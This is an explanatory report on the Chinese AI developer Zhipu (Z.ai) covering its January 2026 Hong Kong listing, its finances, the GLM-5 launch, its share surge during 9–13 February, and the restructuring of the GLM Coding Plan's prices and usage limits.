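# Zhipu's share surge and GLM Coding Plan price rise after GLM-5, February 2026

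## Zhipu, its January 2026 listing and its coding subscription

Zhipu is a Beijing company that develops large language models, the software behind chatbots and coding assistants. It listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange on 8 January 2026. In the week of 9 to 13 February, it released its GLM-5 model and raised the price of the GLM Coding Plan, its subscription for programmers, by at least 30%. Its share price more than doubled that week. Much of the later argument about why concerns facts that were public by 5 February, especially how few of the company's shares could be traded and how low the subscription's price had been.

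### The company and its names

According to Caixin's *This Trio Is Charting the Course for China's Leading AI Developer* (2026), Zhipu's three founders met at the Knowledge Engineering Group of Tsinghua University in Beijing and set up the company in June 2019. Tang Jie, who had worked in the group on an academic search platform called AMiner, became chief scientist. Zhang Peng became chief executive and Liu Debing chairman. LabIndex's *Z.ai* instead names the founders as Tang and Li Juanzi, another Tsinghua computer scientist, who sat on the board at the time of the listing. According to Turing Post, Zhipu added large models to its existing "Knowledge Atlas" business in 2020.

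That phrase was still part of the company's English name when it listed, Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited. HKEX's *Trading Arrangement Notices* list the shares under the short name KNOWLEDGE ATLAS and the code 2513. Abroad, the company has called itself Z.ai since July 2025. HKEX's *Trading Arrangement Notices* (2026) record a later change of its legal name to Z.AI Co., Ltd., with a new short name for the stock from 17 July 2026. English versions of Chinese market reports also call the company "Zhi Spectrum", apparently a literal machine translation of its Chinese name.

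Zhipu's models are called GLM, for General Language Model. They process and generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers also count and bill usage in tokens. Zhipu's main models are open-weight, meaning that the company publishes their trained parameters and anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. One of these is GLM-4.5, released in July 2025. *Zhipu AI (Z.ai) Releases Open-Weights GLM-4.5 Models* describes a family of models trained for tool use and coding, the larger of which has 355 billion parameters, with 32 billion active at any moment. Open weights matter for any price rise because customers who find Zhipu too expensive can, in principle, run the same model themselves or rent it from another host.

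GLM-4.6 followed in September 2025 and GLM-4.7 on 23 December. On the day of the listing, Zhitong Finance's *Zhi Spectrum (02513) rose more than 9% intraday* (2026) reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had ranked GLM-4.7 first among Chinese models and tied with Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet for sixth worldwide. It also reported an internal letter in which Tang said GLM-5 would arrive soon. Investors therefore knew from the first day of trading that a new model was coming, but not how good it would be or what Zhipu would charge for it.

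### Two businesses and a large loss

Zhipu sells its models in two ways. In its on-premise business, it installs a model on the customer's own machines and books the revenue when the customer accepts the work. In its cloud business, Zhipu runs the model itself and customers reach it over the internet, mostly through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. API customers pay by the token. Running a trained model to answer requests, called inference, takes a great deal of computing power. Zhipu must supply that power for its cloud customers, while on-premise customers use their own machines.

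The accounts available to investors in February show the difference. Gross margin here means the share of revenue left after subtracting the direct cost of providing the service, but not the costs of research, marketing and administration.

| RMB million | 2024 | First half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 312.4 | 190.9 |
| of which on-premise | 263.9 (84.5%) | 161.8 (84.8%) |
| of which cloud | 48.5 (15.5%) | 29.1 (15.2%) |
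| On-premise gross margin | 66.0% | 59.1% |
| Cloud gross margin | 3.4% | −0.4% |
| Research and development | 2,195.4 | 1,594.7 |
| Net loss | 2,958.0 | 2,357.9 |

Zhipu earned a decent margin on the software it installed for companies and public bodies. Its cloud business, which includes the coding subscription, brought in less than a sixth of revenue and did not quite cover its direct costs in the first half of 2025.

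Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2025 was more than four times the figure for the first half of 2024, but that comparison starts from a low base, because the first half of 2024 produced only about a seventh of that year's revenue. For the third quarter of 2025, Zhipu estimated much slower growth of over 60%.

Zhipu's loss for the first half of 2025 was more than twelve times its revenue. About RMB429 million of the loss was an accounting charge on earlier investors' special rights, which lapsed with the listing. Research spending accounted for most of the rest. At the end of October 2025, Zhipu had about RMB8.9 billion in cash, short-term investments and committed bank facilities. It had been using up about RMB327 million a month in the first half of the year. At that rate, the money would last a little over two years, even without the proceeds of the listing.

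Computing power was a more difficult constraint, because Zhipu depended on outside suppliers for it. The company had also been on the US government's Entity List since January 2025, so suppliers needed a licence to sell it products and technology covered by American export controls. Zhipu told investors that it had not relied on such items and expected no material harm as long as the restrictions did not widen.

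### The offering of January 2026

Losses on this scale would normally keep a company off the Hong Kong exchange's main board. Zhipu listed under Chapter 18C, a route for specialist technology companies that cannot meet the ordinary financial tests. In *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026), the Beijing city government celebrated Zhipu as the first listed company in the world whose core business is general-purpose AI models. Before then, funds that wanted to own only that kind of business had little to buy.

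Zhipu offered 37,419,500 new shares at HK$116.20 each, or HK$4.35 billion in total, according to *Knowledge Atlas Technology Global Offering and HK Listing* (2026) by Baker McKenzie, the law firm that advised the banks. Baker McKenzie values the whole company at about HK$51 billion, while Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) gives HK$51.8 billion. Both figures are correct, because the higher one matches a share count that includes 5.6 million extra shares the company might still have to issue, and the lower one leaves them out. Either valuation gives a price-to-sales ratio (market capitalisation divided by a year's revenue) of roughly 150, based on Zhipu's 2024 revenue.

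According to Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*, Hong Kong investors applied for 1,159.5 times the shares on offer to them, and international investors for 15.3 times theirs. Eleven cornerstone investors took just under HK$3 billion worth of shares, more than two-thirds of the original offering by value. Cornerstone investors are guaranteed an allocation in return for promising to hold the shares for a set period.

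The shares traded at HK$120 early on the first day, according to Zhitong Finance (2026), but at some point they fell back to the offer price, and China International Capital Corporation, the bank in charge of supporting the price, bought shares. Knowledge Atlas Technology disclosed on 4 February that the bank had bought 722,600 shares at between HK$116.10 and HK$116.20, the last of them on 8 January. Yicai Global reports a first-day close of HK$130.60, up 12.4%, while Caproasia reports HK$131.50, up about 13%.

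According to the same disclosure, the bank later resold those 722,600 shares at prices from HK$190.70 to HK$262.00, making its final sale on 2 February at HK$246.40. Zhipu's shares had therefore more than doubled from the offer price of HK$116.20 a week before the surge began. A percentage gain measured from the offer price includes January's rise as well as February's.

The 5.6 million extra shares came from an over-allotment option. The underwriters had sold 15% more shares than the offering contained, and some buyers had agreed to wait for delivery. If the price had stayed weak, the underwriters could have bought those extra shares on the market, which would have supported the price. Because the price rose, they instead exercised the option in full on 4 February, buying new shares from Zhipu at HK$116.20 each. Zhipu received another HK$632.6 million after costs. Trading in these shares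 was due to start on Monday 9 February, the first day of the week in question.

### Who was allowed to sell

Zhipu's market capitalisation counts every share the company has issued. Most of those shares could not trade.

| Class of share | At listing | After the over-allotment | Share of total after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted shares | 224,528,485 | 224,528,485 | 50.36% |
| H shares converted from unlisted shares | 178,282,205 | 178,282,205 | 39.99% |
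| H shares sold in the offering | 37,419,500 | 43,032,400 | 9.65% |
| Total | 440,230,190 | 445,843,090 | 100% |

An H share is a Hong Kong-traded share in a company incorporated in mainland China. Zhipu also has unlisted ordinary shares. Holders may convert these into H shares only after internal approval, a filing with China's securities regulator and the consent of the Hong Kong exchange.

The 178 million shares in the middle row of the table had been converted and were formally H shares, but their holders had owned them since before the listing and were subject to a lock-up, a period during which they may not sell. Chinese company law sets this period at one year. Beijing Haizhi Technology (2026), which began trading a few weeks after Zhipu, on 13 February 2026, cited that law when it told investors that its existing shareholders could not sell until after 12 February 2027. For Zhipu,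 the equivalent date is in early January 2027. Its earlier backers, who according to Caproasia included Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan, therefore could not sell these shares when the price doubled.

Cornerstone investors also have lock-ups, but theirs are set by contract. The lock-ups for Haizhi's cornerstone investors ranged from six to eleven months. Zhipu's cornerstone investors had taken well over half of the shares in the bottom row, even after the over-allotment.

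The free float is the shares that people can buy and sell, excluding unlisted and locked shares. Zhipu's free float was a fraction of the 9.65%. Public float, a separate term in Hong Kong's rules, refers to shares held by outsiders and can include locked ones. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Monthly Return for Equity Issuer and Hong Kong Depositary Receipts* (2026) confirms that the company met its minimum public float of 10% of all its issued ordinary shares, counting H shares and unlisted shares together, but meeting that minimum gives little indication of how many shares are for sale at a given time.

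Trades in a small pool of shares set Zhipu's share price, and its market capitalisation is that price multiplied by all 446 million shares. Each extra Hong Kong dollar on the share price added about HK$446 million to the total, whether or not the holders of the other shares would have sold at that level.

### How the GLM Coding Plan worked

The subscription is for people who program with a coding agent, software in which a model plans a change, writes the code, runs it and corrects its mistakes over many steps. The best-known coding agent is Claude Code, made by the American company Anthropic. A subscriber to the GLM Coding Plan can keep using Claude Code but set it to send its requests to Zhipu's servers, where a GLM model answers them. The plan supports more than twenty such tools, including Cline and OpenCode.

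An agent uses tokens quickly because it may resend much of the project to the model at each step. With per-token API pricing, each step adds to the bill. The GLM Coding Plan instead charges a flat fee and limits usage within a rolling five-hour window. The limit is counted in prompts, and each user request counts as one prompt, however much work it sets off. BigModel, Zhipu's developer platform in China, estimates in its documentation for a later version of the plan that one prompt leads to 15 to 30 model calls.

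Zhipu offered three tiers, called Lite, Pro and Max. Baumann's *zAI and Cline deliver frontier-level AI coding for just $3* gives the early terms for the first two: $3 a month for 120 prompts every five hours on Lite, and $15 a month for 600 on Pro. The company's press release, *Z.ai Launches GLM Coding Plan, Making Top-Tier AI Development Accessible to All*, published on Barchart, advertised Max as four times the usage of Pro at twice the price, which would be about 2,400 prompts every five hours for $30 a month. The copy on the news site myMotherLode is dated 23 September 2025.

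These prices were very low. Anthropic's top subscription cost $200 a month, and Zhipu advertised Max as having three times that subscription's usage. If BigModel's estimate also held in 2025, a Lite subscriber paying $3 a month would have made 1,800 to 3,600 model calls by using up a single five-hour allowance.

Under a flat fee, the provider's costs rise with use but its income does not. Anthropic had run into this problem in the summer of 2025. Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, quoted the company's announcement of new weekly limits, in which it described one customer who "consumed tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan". A provider can tighten usage limits or raise the fee, and until then it hopes that most subscribers use much less than their allowance. Zhipu had little margin to absorb heavy users, because its cloud business was already failing to cover its direct costs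 in the first half of 2025.

It is harder to tell what subscribers in China paid, because the advertised price often included a discount. AI News Today's *GLM-4.6* (2025) put the subscription at 20 yuan a month in September 2025. A personal blog post, gfish-home's *Claude Alternative Alert*, still listed Lite at 20 yuan around the turn of the year and described a holiday promotion with 50% off a first purchase. The post dates the promotion from December 2024 to January 2025, but it advertises GLM-4.7, so the promotion must have run in the winter of 2025–26. If the 20 yuan already included the discount, the regular price was 40. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* confirms that the company offered first-purchase discounts and abolished them in February 2026. PG's *Is the GLM Coding Plan Lite still available for $9 per quarter?* (2026)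 describes the $3 rate as an early promotional offer that ended around 11 February. The prices most people quoted for the plan before February seem to have been introductory.

On the day of the listing, Zhitong Finance reported that annual recurring revenue had passed 100 million for the coding subscription and 500 million for the cloud platform as a whole, which had been at 20 million ten months earlier. The report gave no currency, but the figures are probably in yuan. Annual recurring revenue projects the current rate of subscription income over a year, so in a business growing this fast it is much higher than the revenue in the accounts. The figures deserve some caution, because the same report said the cloud platform grew by over 900% in 2025, whereas the audited cloud revenue, published only after the February surge, grew by 292.6%. Still, a subscription running at 100 million a year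 would have been a real change for a company whose entire cloud business took in RMB29 million in the first half of 2025.

Short of computing power, Zhipu announced on 21 January 2026, less than two weeks after the listing, that it would cut new sign-ups for the plan to 20% of their previous daily level. AI CERTs' *Zhipu AI Caps Sign-Ups Amid Surging Demand and Compute Strain* (2026) reports that the company's stated reason was to protect existing users from slowdowns at peak times. According to 1001rss' *Computing constraints force China’s Zhipu to restrict sign-ups for AI coding service*, it also promised to crack down on "malicious" use. The limit took effect at 10 a.m. on 23 January, and the quota reset at that hour each day. LongPort adds that existing subscriptions would renew as usual and that Zhipu set no date for lifting the cap.

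In January, Zhipu was prepared to turn away about four in five new customers for its coding plan. The cap is good evidence that demand exceeded what Zhipu could serve at the time, but weaker evidence that it could charge more. Those customers had come for a plan with an entry price of about $3 a month, and nobody yet knew how many would still want it at a higher price.

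## 6 to 13 February 2026: the GLM-5 launch and the share price day by day

### An anonymous model on OpenRouter

On Friday 6 February, two weeks after Zhipu began rationing new coding subscriptions, a free model called Pony Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models through one account. Its maker was anonymous. OpenRouter's *Pony Alpha* (2026) recommended the model for coding, agent work and roleplay, and warned that the provider logged every prompt and answer and might use them to improve the model. Kilo, whose coding agent also offered Pony Alpha for free, told users it could not name the lab.

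AI companies use such releases to test a model on real work before its name can influence opinions. *GLM-5* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, where developers publish many open-weight models, mentions two earlier cases on OpenRouter. Quasar Alpha turned out to be GPT-4.1, and Sherlock Alpha turned out to be Grok 4.1 Fast. According to the same article, Pony Alpha processed more than 40 billion tokens on its first day. Developers were clearly curious about it, but heavy use of a free model is poor evidence of what anyone would pay for it.

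In *Identifying Pony Alpha*, the blogger davedean (2026) made the most careful attempt to trace the model by testing its tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Developers tend to keep the same tokenizer from one model to the next, and an API reports how many tokens each request used. davedean sent a short prompt with and without a test string, then subtracted one count from the other to find how many tokens the hidden tokenizer needed for that string. davedean then ran the same strings through the published tokenizers of four known models.

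Of 17 strings, 16 had the same token count as with the tokenizer of GLM-4, an older Zhipu model. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 matched on 11, and DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 on 10 each. The four tokenizers usually agreed on plain English but differed on more unusual strings. A run of fifteen digits took nine tokens, a count that only GLM-4 matched, and a pair of control markers specific to GLM models took two tokens, compared with six or more in the other three tokenizers. The only mismatch with GLM-4 was on a row of three emoji, which davedean took as a sign that Zhipu had updated its tokenizer for a new model.

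This test could point to Zhipu but could not distinguish GLM-5 from a minor update of GLM-4. To make that distinction, davedean relied on timing, since people online were expecting GLM-5 in February. The post is dated Sunday 8 February, the day before the Hong Kong market reopened.

Wallstreetcn's *Another shift in the programming AI landscape*, published on the evening of 10 February, lists further clues to Pony Alpha's identity. The model answered "I'm GLM" when testers changed its standing instructions, and code submitted to vLLM, an open-source program for running models, already described GLM-5's design. The article also cites a report by Yicai, a Chinese financial news outlet, in which unnamed sources connected Pony Alpha to a confidential project at Zhipu.

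Sources differ on how many users had guessed that Pony Alpha was GLM-5. Wallstreetcn, citing OpenRouter data, puts the share at over 91% of community users. Zhipu's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), says 25% of users guessed Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 20% DeepSeek and 10% Grok, which leaves 45% for GLM-5. The two counts may come from different days, as guesses probably shifted while the clues spread. Either way, anyone trading Zhipu's shares that Monday could have read a well-supported case that the model was Zhipu's.

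### The price, session by session

Zhipu's shares closed at about HK$203 on 6 February, down from the HK$246.40 they had traded at four days earlier.

| Session | Close (HK$) | Change on the day | Gain since 6 February | Day's high (HK$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 6 February | 203.2 | – | – | – |
| Monday 9 February | 276.8 | +36.2% | +36% | at least 282.4 |
| Tuesday 10 February | 317.8 | +14.8% | +56% | about 336 |
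| Wednesday 11 February | 312.5 | −1.7% | +54% | about 350 |
| Thursday 12 February | 402.0 | +28.6% | +98% | about 443 |
| Friday 13 February | about 485 | about +21% | over 138% | 496.0 |

Most of these closing prices are calculated from a later quote and its percentage change from the previous close. ET Net, a Hong Kong market-data service, published timed quotes with these percentages. A quote of HK$332.20, up 20%, on Tuesday morning gives a Monday close of about HK$276.80. Two Monday quotes each give a close of HK$203.2 for the previous Friday, to within ten cents. Tuesday's close is calculated the same way from a quote of HK$340, up 6.99%, in Stock News' *KNOWLEDGE ATLAS Shares Surge Over 10% Again Ahead of GLM-5 Launch*.

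Lv's report for Yicai, *Zhipu's Stock Pops After Chinese AI Startup Upgrades Flagship Model* (2026), gives the close on 12 February. *AI Firm's Stock Soars 138% in Five Days, A-Share Listing Advances* (Deep News, 2026) reports a rise of over 138% in the five sessions to 13 February, which implies a close of roughly HK$484 to HK$485 that day. The highs for 10, 11 and 12 February are calculated from percentage gains in press reports, so they could be off by a few dollars.

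### Three sessions before the launch

The biggest daily gain of the week came on Monday, before Zhipu had released GLM-5 or acknowledged Pony Alpha as its own. The shares were up 29.8% shortly after lunch and 39% at 14:40, and they closed 36% higher. The over-allotment shares were due to start trading that day, but they held the price back little, if at all.

On Tuesday the shares rose more than 21% during trading and closed just under 15% up, according to iTiger's *Shares of AI Model Pioneer Surge Over 21% During Trading*. Wallstreetcn reported a two-day rise of 60% and a market capitalisation that at one point exceeded HK$150 billion. Both are intraday figures, because the two-day gain at the close was 56% and the shares closed below the HK$336 needed for a capitalisation of HK$150 billion.

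The shares rose by more than 10% again early on Wednesday 11 February, taking their gain since the previous Friday above 70%. Stock News reported that figure while still describing GLM-5 as upcoming. By the close, the shares had fallen slightly below Tuesday's level, and their gain since Friday was back to 54%. Reports that Zhipu rose by over 70% before the launch are therefore accurate for the day's high but not for the close.

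Trading was thin. Turnover on Wednesday had reached HK$292 million when Stock News took its quote, equivalent to fewer than 900,000 of 446 million shares at around HK$340 each.

### What Zhipu released

Sources give two launch dates. Willison's *GLM-5* (2026) was written on 11 February, after he had tried the model through OpenRouter, and Hugging Face also dates the release to that day. Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Launches New Model Better at Coding, Learning* (2026) dates the official release to Thursday 12 February. The later date probably reflects a post on the social network Weibo in which, according to GMT8 Press' *Wisepilot open-sourced GLM-5, confirming its previous anonymous appearance on OpenRouter* (2026), Zhipu announced the open-source release and confirmed that Pony Alpha had been GLM-5. The exact hour of release matters little for the share price. Even if the model came out during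 trading on the 11th, the shares ended that day lower, and Thursday was the first full session after the release.

GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, about twice as many as GLM-4.5. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 40 billion of them for each token. Zhipu trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens, up from 23 trillion for GLM-4.5. Zhipu also adopted sparse attention, a technique from its competitor DeepSeek in which the model looks back only at the most relevant parts of a long text. The *GLM-5* report estimates that this cuts attention computation by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on long inputs. The saving was useful because coding agents constantly produce such inputs and Zhipu was short of computing power.

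GLM-5's weights are available under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and resell them, but few customers could avoid paying Zhipu's prices by running the model themselves. Willison says the download is 1.51 terabytes, and Hugging Face estimates that running even a compressed version takes at least eight Nvidia H200 data-centre chips.

Hugging Face also mentions a Reuters report that Zhipu trained GLM-5 entirely on Huawei chips, and adds that Zhipu had not confirmed it. The technical report makes a narrower claim, that Zhipu adapted the finished model to run on seven Chinese chip platforms, including Huawei's.

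The press mostly cited two results. Artificial Analysis gave GLM-5 a score of 50 on its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests, against 42 for GLM-4.7. GLM-5 ranked first among open-weight models and was the first of them to reach 50. It ranked fourth in the world, behind Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, according to an AI-generated summary attached to Caixin Global's article. The other result was a score of 77.8% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software.

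| Share of tasks solved, February 2026 | GLM-5 | GLM-4.7 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8% | 73.8% | 80.9% |
| SWE-rebench (recent tasks) | 42.1% | 41.3% | 43.8% |
| Zhipu's own test of chained coding tasks | 52.3% | 43.0% | 61.6% |

Zhipu told the press that GLM-5 came close to Claude Opus 4.5 in real programming, and many market reports repeated the claim. The figures in GLM-5's technical report only partly support it. GLM-5 was within about three points of Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, but nine points behind on chained tasks, the kind of job people buy a coding agent for. In these tasks, each change builds on the last, and an early mistake can break later work.

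SWE-rebench tests models on newly collected tasks that they are unlikely to have seen in training. GLM-5 scored less than one point higher on it than its predecessor, GLM-4.7, a difference within the margin of error. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released by then, solved 52.9% of the same tasks.

These standings are from February. Zhipu has since released GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2, and its project page, *GLM 5*, describes GLM-5.2 as far ahead of GLM-5.1 on standard coding tests.

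### Thursday and Friday

On Thursday the shares climbed for most of the day. ET Net reported a 15% gain at 10:37, and a midday review on Futu, a brokerage site, put it at 24%. By the afternoon it was over 40%, according to Wallstreetcn's *KNOWLEDGE ATLAS up 40%, MINIMAX-WP up 25%, the chip sector also soared!* (2026). The shares peaked at a 42% gain, then closed at HK$402, about 9% below the peak. Zhipu announced the GLM Coding Plan price rise the same day, so Thursday's share price cannot be used to separate the effect of the model from that of the subscription price rise.

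The shares jumped again at Friday's open and were quoted at HK$479.80 at 9:40 and HK$488.80 a minute later. *Zhipu's 120% surge in HK highlights China's new AI market favorites* (Bloomberg, 2026) reported a record of HK$492. The price then rose further, to a day's high of HK$496, up 23.4%, according to *Chinese AI app Zhipu plans Shanghai float after soaring 320%* (Ng, Bloomberg, 2026).

Ng reported mainly on Zhipu's plan for a second stock market listing. In a document filed on Wednesday 11 February, Zhipu named two banks, Guotai Haitong and China International Capital Corporation, to advise it on listing on Shanghai's Star Market, a board for technology companies. The filing concerned "tutoring", the stage in which banks prepare a company before it applies to list, so a share sale was still some way off.

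Deep News reports that Zhipu had already registered for tutoring for a mainland listing in April 2025, before it turned to Hong Kong, with China International Capital Corporation as its only adviser. It now withdrew that registration and made a new one with a second bank. Companies usually list on the mainland first and in Hong Kong later, and Ng describes Zhipu as the first of the recent Chinese technology listings to try the reverse. Chelsey Tam, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, told Ng that mainland-listed shares still traded at higher valuations than Hong Kong ones, which was one attraction of listing there.

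### How much came before the launch

By Thursday's close the shares had gained about HK$199 since the previous Friday, almost exactly doubling in price. About HK$109 of that gain, or 55%, came before Thursday's session. Measured to Friday's close, the proportion falls to 39%, but this understates the early gains because a given percentage rise adds more dollars when the price is higher. In percentage terms, the gains were almost equal, at 54% in the three sessions before the launch and 55% in the two sessions after it.

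About half of the surge therefore happened while GLM-5 was still a well-founded rumour and before the price rise was announced. That half needs an explanation other than the launch itself.

### Figures that seem to disagree

Several other numbers for the same week are in circulation, and most of them fit the table once they have the right hour attached.

HK$443 was the high on Thursday 12 February, not the closing price. It matches a 42% rise from Wednesday's HK$312.50, which comes to just under HK$444. The shares closed up 28.6% on Thursday, so 28% and 29% are the same gain, truncated in one case and rounded up in the other. The 30% in Deep News' *Knowledge Atlas Stuns Market with Historic Surge* is either a looser rounding or a reading from slightly earlier. Hugging Face reports a 34% rise on "the day of release", which it gives as 11 February, but the shares fell that day. A 34% rise from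 Wednesday's price would be about HK$419, a level the shares passed on Thursday but did not hold.

Valuations went out of date just as fast. The US$18 billion figure matches Wednesday's close, when 446 million shares at HK$312.50 were worth about HK$139 billion. By Thursday's close they were worth HK$179 billion, or nearly US$23 billion. Deep News said the company's value was approaching HK$200 billion that Thursday, so it must have used the day's high. At Friday's close Zhipu was worth about HK$216 billion, some HK$126 billion more than a week earlier.

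Ng measures the 320% gain since the listing from the offer price, while Lv measures from the first day's close in saying that the shares had more than tripled.

Bloomberg's weekly gain of "around 120 percent" is harder to explain. It appears in the same sentence as the record of HK$492, but a rise from HK$203.20 to HK$492 is 142%. Bloomberg may have calculated the percentage when the shares were near HK$447, up about 11% on the day. The shares had gained 98% by Thursday's close and were up 22% on Friday, so Bloomberg may instead have added the two figures to get 120%, when compounding them gives 142%. For the full week, Deep News' 138% is the better figure because it runs from close to close.

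### MiniMax and the wider market

The Hong Kong market as a whole did not rise that week. Bloomberg reported that the Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks large technology companies, was little changed. The broader Hang Seng Index was down 0.89% at midday on Thursday. On Friday, the day of Zhipu's record, it was down more than 500 points, or nearly 2%, in the early afternoon (ET Net, 2026).

MiniMax is a closer comparison, because it also develops its own large models and listed in Hong Kong in January. Its shares gained around 40% over the week, according to Bloomberg. Investors were clearly buying Chinese model developers as a group, but Zhipu's shares rose far more, by nearly 140%.

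MiniMax's 40% gain, however, is an imperfect measure of what Zhipu would have gained without GLM-5. MiniMax launched its own coding model, M2.5, on Thursday, and Wallstreetcn reported that its shares were up more than 21% that day. Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek also had new models out or on the way before the Lunar New Year holiday. Investors' enthusiasm extended beyond companies that build large models. Shares in the chip designer Iluvatar CoreX were up 25% on Thursday afternoon. On Tuesday, the online publisher China Literature rose slightly more than Zhipu, which gained just under 15%.

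## The February price rise: terms, stated reasons and economics

Zhipu announced the price rise on WeChat on Thursday 12 February. *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises* (Li and Cash, Reuters, 2026) reported that the price of the GLM Coding Plan would rise by at least 30% immediately, but not for existing subscribers. According to Wallstreetcn's *KNOWLEDGE ATLAS Raises Prices by Another 10% and Releases GLM-5.1, Stock Surges!* (2026), Zhipu also ended the discount on first purchases but kept smaller discounts for customers who paid quarterly or annually.

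Other accounts date the change to 11 February, mostly because of time zones. One US copy of the Reuters story is timestamped 6:39 p.m. on 11 February but has a Beijing dateline of 12 February. If the timestamp is in US Eastern or Central time, it corresponds to about 7:40 or 8:40 on Thursday morning in Beijing, so the news was probably out before Hong Kong trading opened at 9:30. The launch of GLM-5 adds to the confusion about the date. Wallstreetcn's *GLM-5 is a sensation, KNOWLEDGE ATLAS's market value doubled in five days* (2026) says Pony Alpha's identity was revealed on the night of 11 February.

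### Prices and limits by tier

The 30% increase is hard to find in the Chinese price list. jia.je's *AI Coding Plan*, a personal website that logs changes to coding subscriptions, records the regular monthly prices before and after 12 February. Zhipu AI's *老用户权益说明* (2026), a notice to existing users, confirms the later prices and lists discounts of 10% for quarterly payment and 20% for annual payment.

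| China, yuan per month | Lite | Pro | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular price before | 40 | 200 | 400 |
| Regular price after | 49 | 149 | 469 |
| Change | +22.5% | −25.5% | +17.3% |
| New customer's first quarter, before | 18 | 90 | 180 |
| New customer's first quarter, after | 44.1 | 134.1 | 422.1 |
| Change | +145.0% | +49.0% | +134.5% |
| Prompts per five hours, before | 120 | 600 | 2,400 |
| Prompts per five hours, after | 80 | 400 | 1,600 |

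The regular price of Pro fell by a quarter, while Lite and Max rose by less than 30%. Zhipu also cut the five-hour prompt allowance by a third on every tier, so the price per prompt rose by 84% on Lite, 76% on Max and 12% on Pro. Zhipu announced a minimum price rise of 30%, but this holds on all three tiers only for new customers who would otherwise have received the first-purchase discount.

For that customer, the rise was well above 30%. gfish-home gives first-quarter prices of 54, 270 and 540 yuan during the winter promotion. From 12 February, the same three months cost 132.30, 402.30 and 1,266.30 yuan. A new Lite customer paid nearly two and a half times as much for two-thirds of the five-hour allowance. However, the promotion was due to end on 15 January, so the discount may have been smaller by early February, which would make the rise from then smaller too.

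Overseas prices followed a similar pattern. Baumann reported prices of $3 for Lite and $15 for Pro, but these covered only the first month, and PG puts Lite at $6 after that. If Zhipu halved the first month's price on every tier, the regular prices were $30 for Pro and $60 for Max. codingplan-run-fast-cf.pages.dev's *GLM Coding Plan* lists monthly prices after the rise of $10 for Lite, $30 for Pro and $80 for Max. OneDollarVPS's *Z.ai GLM-5 vs MiniMax M2.5 vs Kimi K2.5* (2026) gives quarterly prices of $27, $81 and $216 as of 13 February, which equal three months at those prices less 10%.

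| Overseas, US dollars per month | Lite | Pro | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month before | 3 | 15 | 30 |
| Regular price before | 6 | 30 (inferred) | 60 (inferred) |
| Regular price after | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Paid by the quarter, after | 9 | 27 | 72 |

On these figures, the price of Lite rose by 67% and that of Max by 33%, while Pro did not change. TrendForce's *Rising Costs and Demand Drive China's LLM Price Jump* (2026), citing the Chinese financial site chinastarmarket.cn, reports that overseas subscription prices rose by 30% to 60%. That range is close to the increases for Lite and Max but does not fit Pro.

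The larger change for heavy users came two days later. Until then the plan had no weekly limit, so a Lite subscriber could in theory use 120 prompts every five hours, or about 4,000 a week. Few people program around the clock, but an automated agent could reach that total. According to jia.je, Zhipu introduced weekly limits of 320 prompts for Lite, 1,600 for Pro and 6,400 for Max on 14 February, then raised them to 400, 2,000 and 8,000 on 16 February. The weekly maximum for new subscribers was therefore about a tenth of the old one. *Plan Update Announcement* (2026), a notice Zhipu published for overseas customers in July, lists the same five-hour and weekly limits for the plan it had been selling abroad.

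Zhipu advertised these limits in prompts, but jia.je's tests in January suggest that it enforced them in tokens. A Lite subscriber could use 40 million input and output tokens in five hours, or about 333,000 for each of the 120 advertised prompts. A customer running very long tasks would therefore have run out well before the 120th prompt. On 12 February jia.je retested an existing Lite subscription and found the 40 million unchanged, so existing subscribers had kept their old allowance as well as their old price.

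### The API price

TrendForce reports that overseas API fees also rose, by 67% to 100%, with GLM-5. *GLM-5 Scales Up* lists the new model's prices per million tokens as $1.00 for input, $0.20 for cached input (text the system has already processed and stored) and $3.20 for output. If the 67% refers to uncached input, the earlier price was about $0.60.

The higher API price applied to GLM-5 and did not necessarily raise bills for customers who stayed with GLM-4.7. jia.je's later price list for China still includes GLM-4.7 at lower rates. API customers could choose whether to pay more for GLM-5, but new coding plan subscribers paid the new fee even if they used only GLM-4.7.

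The API price also affects what a subscription is worth, because the API is the main alternative for someone who wants the same model from Zhipu. As the API price rises, a flat fee becomes more attractive, and a heavy subscriber gains more by using the full allowance.

### What Zhipu gave as its reasons

In the WeChat notice, as translated by Wallstreetcn, Zhipu's first reason for the price rise was a "rapid increase in user base and call volume". The company said it was spending more on computing power and model improvements to keep the service stable under heavy load. On X, it said all its chips were already running at their limit.

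Zhipu's other actions that week fit its complaint about chips. Stock News' *KNOWLEDGE ATLAS Releases GLM-5 as Open Source, Upgrades GLM Coding Plan* reported on 12 February that only Max subscribers could use GLM-5 at first, because computing resources were short. OneDollarVPS reported that Pro subscribers had access by 13 February. Lite subscribers, whose price had just risen by the largest percentage, were still limited to GLM-4.7.

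Zhipu also continued to limit daily sales. On 13 February Wallstreetcn reported that the day's subscriptions sold out in seconds despite the higher price, and that developers who missed out waited for the next batch at 10:00. The article is very enthusiastic about GLM-5, but the sell-out is plausible because Zhipu had cut sales in January to a fifth of their previous level. Demand at the new price clearly exceeded the quota, but the speed of the sale doesn't show by how much, since a small enough quota sells out at almost any price.

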